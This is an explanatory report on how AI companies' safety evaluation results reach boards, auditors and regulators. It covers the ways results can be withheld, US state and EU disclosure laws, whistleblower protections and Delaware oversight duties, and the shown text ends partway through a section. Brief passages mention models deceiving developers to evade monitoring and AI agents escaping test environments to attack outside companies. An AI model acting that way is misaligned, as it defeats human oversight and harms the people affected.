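# How boards, auditors and regulators detect withheld safety results at AI companies

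## How safety results reach a board, an auditor or a regulator

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run most of these tests themselves. They also publish safety frameworks, which list the risks each company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A new model usually comes with a system card, a report that summarises its safety evaluations.

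Directors, auditors, regulators and the public mostly learn about a model's dangers from what the company tells them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Many of them work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they have a stake in the remedy they propose, but the observation is hard to dispute. Concealment, in the broad sense that matters for oversight, means keeping a result from someone entitled to it, whatever the motive, by withholding, delaying or softening it, reporting selectively, or not running the test.

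### The path of one result

Suppose a researcher asks an unreleased model about the laboratory work behind a known pathogen, and it answers well enough that someone with only basic training might get real help from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail where such a result goes. OpenAI calls this level of ability "High" and commits to not releasing a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so such a result can delay a launch.

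The researcher has more discretion than is apparent from the final score. The score depends on which version of the model the researcher tests, how many attempts it gets, what tools it can use and how often it refuses. OpenAI's rule is to test a version that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings, and to treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone still has to decide whether the set-up is good enough, and a researcher with an alarming score can usually find a reason to run the test again, often a good one because tests do break.

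The team then compiles the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any remarks that affect how to interpret them. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the determination also rests on "holistic judgment", including judgment about how sound the test was. A drafter can therefore respond to a bad score by raising doubts about the test, without writing anything false. In August 2026, there was a dispute over who does this work at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each risk area all report to its head of safety.

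The report then goes from the team to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel can determine whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, if necessary without the panel.

The system card comes after that decision and is the last point at which the company can reword the result before outsiders read it. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for a major release, but it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety.

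The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the strongest formal powers on this path. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. The committee can review decisions and require reports from executives, and the board can reverse executives' decisions. But directors have to know that there is something to ask about, and under OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says only that the advisory group and the committee "may" review and oversee the company's determinations, which does not commit the company to a fixed routine.

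Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the steps in a similar order. Staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board, only after approving the report. Including the criticism is useful because objections that the executives overruled still reach the directors. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the risk.

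Outside reviewers mostly get access when the company invites them. OpenAI brings in third-party testers if it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Anthropic commits to an outside review when a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, describes the capability condition as a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review itself, which makes the arrangement less dependent on the company's executives.

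Safety results reach a regulator last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, provides for a model report on each covered model. When a safety incident occurs, OpenAI's own staff triage and investigate it, then determine whether it meets the legal criteria for reporting. Legal requirements vary by jurisdiction, but in each case the company assesses the facts first.

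Unfavorable safety results do sometimes get through a company's whole reporting process. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Some steps in that process may change, because Constantin (2026) reported a few weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework as Astra approached that level.

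### Forms of concealment

The biology result could fail to arrive in at least seven ways:

- Withholding: the team leaves the result out of the report it sends to the advisory panel.
- Delay: the board receives the result two weeks after the release.
- Selecting among runs: the model crosses the threshold in two runs out of five, and the team reports one of the other three.
- Softening the summary: "gave working instructions" becomes "showed some relevant knowledge".
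- Narrowing the question: the company reports only how the model behaves with its safeguards switched on.
- Not running the test: managers drop a trial with human novices because it would finish after the launch date.
- Restricting access: an outside evaluator gets four days with the model and none of the internal test records.

These examples are invented, but the pressures behind them are familiar. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists testing a model only with its safeguards on among known shortcomings. A model tested only this way looks less dangerous than it would be if users got round the safeguards after release.

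Several of these forms involve no false statement. A report of one run out of five can be accurate and still lack completeness, meaning that it doesn't cover every relevant test the company ran. Checking the reported number will not reveal the other four runs.

Safety results can also be misleading without anyone intending it. In the version log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) preserves an October 2024 review of where it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The testers had not let the model reason in writing, or had not taken the best of several attempts. Tests for dangerous abilities need to capture the model's best attempt, so these omissions make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the tests were unlikely to have substantially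 understated the model's abilities, and it had noted the gaps in its internal report. That is the company's own assessment, but nothing in the episode suggests an attempt to hide anything.

Haste and division of labour can both keep a safety result from the board without anyone intending it. An engineer may know that a third of the test questions crashed, while the colleague who writes the system card sees only an average. The directors then approve a release on a wrong picture of the risk, just as they would if someone had lied to them. The remedy depends on intent. Better records and more time would fix the crashed-test problem, but they would do much less against an executive who wants to hide the result and may also control the records. Brundage and colleagues describe a case between the two, in which safety teams come under internal pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to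 meet a launch date.

### The checkers and what they can demand

Executives can demand any result from their staff. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. Independent directors can question executives, ask for documents and, with the rest of the board, replace the chief executive. Boards usually delegate detailed oversight to a committee, such as an audit or safety committee. Directors meet periodically and do not run their own tests.

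Internal audit exists partly to fill that gap. An internal audit team checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, places it in the Three Lines Model, a scheme common in finance. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the other two are working. In the biology example, an internal auditor could ask for the log of all five runs. Schuett argues that AI developers need such a team but warns that senior management can capture it.

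An external auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and signs a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted a few early reviews at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels therefore rely heavily on the company's honesty, which seriously limits their use for detecting concealment.

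External evaluators have a narrower role: they test a model or investigate an incident, but do not necessarily certify that the company followed its rules. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides their work into confirming the company's tests, applying different methods to the same safety claims, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Repeating a test can reveal a wrong number, and using a different method can reveal a danger that the company missed or left out, but neither shows how many tests the company ran. Even repeating a test may require a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to provide.

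How much an outsider can learn and report therefore depends heavily on the access terms, the agreed limits on what it may see, for how long, on which questions, and what it may publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades the sharing of internal results from minimal, where the company only makes assertions about its test runs, including any that conflict, to comprehensive, where it hands over full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards. Publication rights matter as much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Frontier Risk Report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for that report and let METR publish without their approval, but the published text still omits some supporting context without marking each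 omission.

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can demand whatever a statute entitles it to, under threat of penalty. Government testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have examined models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, but this testing has depended on the companies' cooperation.

All of these checkers depend on the company they check. Directors rely on executives for their briefings. The company pays its internal auditors and commonly pays its external auditors too. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Regulators start from the company's own filings. Anthropic tries to reduce this dependence by barring reviewers with a financial interest in the company, avoiding those whose income depends entirely on AI developers, and giving the trust a veto over the choice of reviewer.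 These measures address pay, but the reviewer still starts from a report that Anthropic wrote.

### Legitimate grounds for secrecy

Some results should not be public. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous to publish, and a precise account of how a safeguard fails would help people defeat it. Companies also have to protect trade secrets in their training methods, honor contracts with third parties, and comply with privacy and export-control law. Anthropic lists similar grounds for redacting its risk reports and promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and, where it can, briefly explain the reason.

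Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a passage was removed because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, so someone who has read the full version has to confirm the reason. Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and asks any external reviewer to comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers hold only narrowly defined redaction rights, and that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Most reasons for keeping a result from the public apply only weakly to a director or an inspector who is bound to secrecy.

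### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence shows how often results are withheld or which check finds them. Laws and company policies establish who is entitled to a result, but not whether that person received it. Economic theory predicts when a company gains by staying silent and what others should infer from its silence, given assumptions that may not hold. Case histories trace how hidden results came out, so they omit those that never did. Statistics on detected misconduct also miss undetected cases, although researchers can sometimes estimate their share. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as who pays the auditor, but usually in a simpler setting than a real company. Trials of technical verification can show that a method works without showing that any company would submit to it. Much of the strongest evidence comes from finance, aviation, medicine and pollution control. Inspectors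 in those fields have had decades to settle what counts as a test and what counts as a bad result, while AI developers and their checkers still disagree about both.

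## What laws and public pledges require companies to report

Three US states have passed laws on what the largest AI developers must disclose about safety, but only California's is in force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy most of California's definitions word for word. The European Union asks for more detail and can impose much larger fines, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

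The rules differ mostly in whether outsiders may check what a company reports about its test results, and in how much they may see.

### Companies that the state laws reach

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic as subject to the Illinois law, which uses the same two tests. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, is therefore out of date in listing OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they qualify depends on how much computing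 power they used to train their models, which each company knows better than any outsider.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will require each large frontier developer to file a statement naming its owners and contacts. Both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed, which should reduce guesswork for outsiders. A developer that operates without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

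A developer that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish any test results, and the civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers.

The laws also cover a limited set of dangers. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. An evaluation showing that a model gives dangerous medical advice would fall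 outside that definition.

### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

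A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the state can take it to court. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a particular trial with human novices.

The rule most directly relevant to test results requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Large frontier developers must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they conducted under their framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

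The duty to publish a transparency report is narrow. A summary can reduce five test runs to one sentence. The duty covers only assessments under the framework, and a test that a researcher ran on a hunch may not count as one. It also starts only when the company makes the model available to third parties, which does not include lending it to an outside evaluator. A company that shelves a model after a bad result, or keeps it for its own engineers, doesn't have to publish a report on it.

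For models in internal use, California's SB 53 requires a company to send summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company must do this every three months unless it specifies another "reasonable schedule". New York and Illinois have nearly the same rule, except that the state must agree to any other schedule. The California office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests.

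Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
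- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list does not include bad test scores. Even the deception category, which requires no injury, excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as high and reports that advocates of regulation want a lower one. After AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials in September 2026 to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents." His request suggests that the current definition misses at least some such cases.

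SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. Even accurate statements can be misleading if they leave something out. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company would have a defence if it left out a result because it honestly and reasonably thought the test had not worked properly.

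Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act contains no similar duty to keep the logs of tests that never appeared in a document, which is a serious gap for an investigator looking for omitted results.

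The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could hurt a company in other ways, but the fine alone is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The statute supports the part about trust better than the part about verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act does not authorise it to inspect a model, order a test or demand raw results. LawAI also finds that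 the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 and would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. CalMatters describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed.

### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its framework and transparency-report rules closely follow California's. The main difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has,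 so it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

The RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can consider additional reporting requirements through rulemaking, so the state may be able to close some gaps without another vote in the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

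Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours starting in January 2027. They must have a framework and undergo yearly audits starting in January 2028.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for that work, including unredacted versions of whatever it published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can forbid copying or restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make it harder to compare hundreds of test records with a summary.

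The signed audit report must state whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess internal controls, explain the method and identify the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Those details could help readers judge how much assurance the report provides, because a report based on policy documents and interviews provides much less than one based on test logs.

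Under the Illinois act, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement in other industries.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If those offices request access to the report, they again get it "with redactions". The enacted text is therefore weaker than some descriptions of the law, which say the state receives the full report and the public a redacted summary. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but it does not require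 the company to hand one over. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so a court could later order its release.

Penalties in Illinois follow the New York scale: $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Skipping the audit is a violation. A company isn't penalized just because an audit finds serious problems, but the problems themselves may be violations.

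### California's rules for auditors

California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes how they fit together.

Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not take a job where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. The agency can investigate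 violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an independent verification organisation. It must then report every year on its methods, governance and any funding sources relevant to its independence. AI companies have an incentive to be audited under the law because it may give them some legal protection. If someone sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage more audits, but it could also encourage companies to shop for undemanding ones, which the independence rules only partly prevent.

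Newsom sped up this timetable nine days later with Executive Order N-9-26 (2026). The order cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. It requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The deadline for the auditor register is 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked for advice, due in November, on whether to place auditors inside AI companies and whether to require outside verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

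In the Governor's announcement of 18 November 2026, California recommended going much further than existing law, with mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment against standards set by the state rather than the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that experts also proposed a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, auditor licences that the state could revoke, and possibly having officials assign auditors to companies. A staff member of METR, a testing organisation, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to the same article. The recommendations are still proposals, and legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December.

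### The European Union's power to demand results

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

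Companies that signed the safety chapter send their frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for overseeing these models. They also send a report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on the European market. The report covers the company's evaluations and includes random samples of inputs and outputs, so officials see at least some raw material. The first report of a serious incident is due within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

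The AI Act also lets the Commission check what a company reports. The Commission can request documents and further information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. It can request access to the model for these evaluations, including source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

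A company can incur such a fine for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a request. If officials ask for every biological evaluation of a model and the company leaves one out, it can be fined for the omission even if everything else in the answer is true. But officials have to ask a broad enough question, and they still need some way to discover that the answer was incomplete. The American state laws have no equivalent provision.

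Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Federal pledges

The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that withholds a result it promised to share breaks a pledge but not a law. Because the federal framework for testing models is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it entitles the government to every relevant result or only to those a company selects.

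State law can give a voluntary pledge some legal force. If a company publicly claims to share all its catastrophic-risk evaluations with the government but does not, the claim could violate California's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk. A company that makes no such claim avoids that legal risk, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague commitments.

For incident reporting, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

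### How an employee can report a hidden result

Every check described so far depends on someone suspecting that a result is missing. The people who ran the test or read the draft report are the most likely to know, and SB 53 gives some of them a protected way to speak up.

The act's strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The act doesn't settle how far this category extends, but LawAI thinks it probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

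Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees. For example, an evaluator who sees that a damaging trial has disappeared from a draft system card could report it without giving a name. The company must then provide monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

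That quarterly step is unusually useful for a board because the act requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses", so a one-line summary from management may not satisfy it. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person but must still share it with the other officers and directors. The act does not specify who runs the reporting channel, so a manager close to the accused could be the first to open the report.

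The law sets a lower standard for using the internal reporting channel than for protection against retaliation. An employee can submit a report if they believe in "good faith" that the information shows a danger or violation, but they need "reasonable cause" to believe it to have a legal claim under the same section after retaliation. Reasonable cause requires some objective basis as well as honesty. An evaluator who honestly misreads an incomplete log might therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company retaliates. LawAI identifies this inconsistency as a weakness. It matters particularly for hidden results because an employee who has seen only part of the evidence may struggle to show reasonable cause.

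An employee who qualifies has fairly strong legal remedies. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily block the retaliation and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that California's act specifically authorises covered employees to sue, whereas the New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over violations.

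LawAI also criticizes California's rules for not protecting contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation either, even if they take part in a government investigation. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. LawAI also argues that the definition of catastrophic risk makes it hard for employees to know whether a danger is large enough to report, since a risk of 49 deaths would fall short.

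There is a reasonable case for limiting these reports to staff responsible for safety. They are usually best placed to judge a danger, so the limit should make the reports better informed, as LawAI acknowledges. Other employees also have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee with reasonable cause to report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore be protected when reporting a false system card to the authorities.

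The gap in SB 53's rules on retaliation is much more serious for contractors. An outside tester may know about a bad result before any company director does, and the company can end the tester's contract without breaking those rules. The experts who advised California in November recommended extending protection to contractors and former employees.

The Illinois act copies the internal channel almost exactly. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation "in good faith", which removes some of the uncertainty over the two standards. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but LawAI notes that the state's general law already covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health and safety.

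In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel through which people with a professional connection to an AI developer can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

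The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect contractors too. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law. Newsom's September 2026 order still cited "inaction by Congress" on AI.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it adds | Main deadlines | Who receives the information | Maximum penalty |
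|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California; in force | Published framework, summaries of test results, employee channel | Results by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York; from January 2027 | Faster incident reports; power to add requirements by rule | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
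| SB 315, Illinois; from January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028; employee channel | Incidents as in New York; redacted audit report within 30 days | Public; emergency management agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Rules for auditors, with no duty on developers to hire one | Register due by December 2027; compulsory from 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
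| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; enforceable since August 2026 | Power to demand information and evaluate models | Model report normally by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One omitted result

Suppose a company with a model ready for release runs a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. The novices who use the model do much better than those who don't. The company's automated tests suggested less risk, so its executives publish those results in the system card and leave out the trial.

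In California, the first issue is whether the trial was an assessment under the company's own framework. If it was, the system card should have summarised it, and the omission could cost the company up to $1 million. If the framework promised only "appropriate evaluations", the company could argue that the trial was exploratory research, and the state would then have to rely on the ban on misleading statements. A card claiming that "our evaluations found no meaningful help for novices" would be false. The case would be harder if the card accurately reported only the automated tests, because the state would have to show that omitting the trial made the card materially misleading. The company might respond, perhaps correctly, that the trial was too small to trust.

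The incident rules would not require the company to report the trial result, because a trial result is not an incident. If the company's own staff also use the model, the company might have to send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of that use, but only in summary.

From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have a better chance of finding the omission, because the auditor could ask for the records behind the system card and compare them with the published account. But the act does not require the company to keep a register of every test it starts, so an auditor who doesn't know about the trial may have nothing to compare. The AI Office could ask for all evaluations of the model's biological abilities and fine the company for an incomplete answer. Of these rules, this one fits the omission most closely, but it depends on officials sending such a request and then learning that something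 was missing.

An employee who worked on the trial could supply that knowledge. The employee could use the internal channel, which should bring the omission to the directors within a quarter, though possibly after the release. Company law determines what the directors must then do. The employee could also go straight to the Attorney General, and would be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the omission broke the law or hid a catastrophic danger. If the company had hired an outside laboratory to run the trial, the laboratory's staff would also know the result, but SB 53 would not protect them if they reported it.

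## What directors must be told and who checks it for them

Under SB 53, an employee's report that the company left out a trial should reach the directors within a quarter. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely determines what their directors must do about such a report and what they should have found out without one.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

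Directors of Delaware corporations must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, but they don't have to investigate everything the company does. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in its 1996 *Caremark* decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006. Directors break it if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its warnings.

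*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the closest of these cases to the problem of hidden safety tests. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants and managers knew, but the board minutes recorded no discussion of the problem. The directors had heard some good news about food safety and none of the alarming reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was the central risk for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about it. The company's compliance with routine food regulations was not a defense, because it did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. The parties later settled for $60 million.

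A court would probably consider dangerous model behaviour just as central to a company that mainly sells AI models. In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Boeing's board after two fatal crashes.

Most of these suits still fail. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder usually has to show, with specific facts, that most of the directors could not fairly decide whether to bring it. The shareholder needs those facts before the lawsuit gives any access to witnesses or internal files. The shareholder must also show that the directors acted in bad faith and not just negligently, which usually means they knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors who made an honest attempt to set up a reporting system are therefore fairly well protected, even if the system was poor. Courts are also much readier to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging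 a business risk. This used to be a serious obstacle to any suit over AI safety tests, because hardly any law governed the tests. SB 53 makes some failures to report results illegal, which should help a plaintiff.

A more basic weakness of the duty is that directors have a stronger defence when executives hide a result well. Directors who get regular safety briefings and see nothing wrong in them have probably met their duty, even if an executive removed the worst result beforehand.

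In January 2023 the Court of Chancery partly closed this gap by ruling, in a case about McDonald's, that officers owe a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court said officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own area and pass serious warnings upwards. A head of safety who deliberately left a bad evaluation out of a board paper could face such a claim. Plaintiffs still have to prove bad faith, and the duty does not cover researchers who are not officers. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

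Shareholders usually ask for company records before suing, to find the specific facts they need. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing for which they have some credible evidence. The plaintiff in *Marchand* relied on minutes he got this way. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the papers directors received. A shareholder could therefore probably get the board paper on a model release, but would find it much harder to get the raw test results that show what the paper left out.

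### Who can overrule the executives

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares governance at nine AI companies, using published documents and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It scores missing information about whistleblowing policies as zero, so a low score may only mean that a company has published little. The table draws mainly on the index's evidence for four of the companies.

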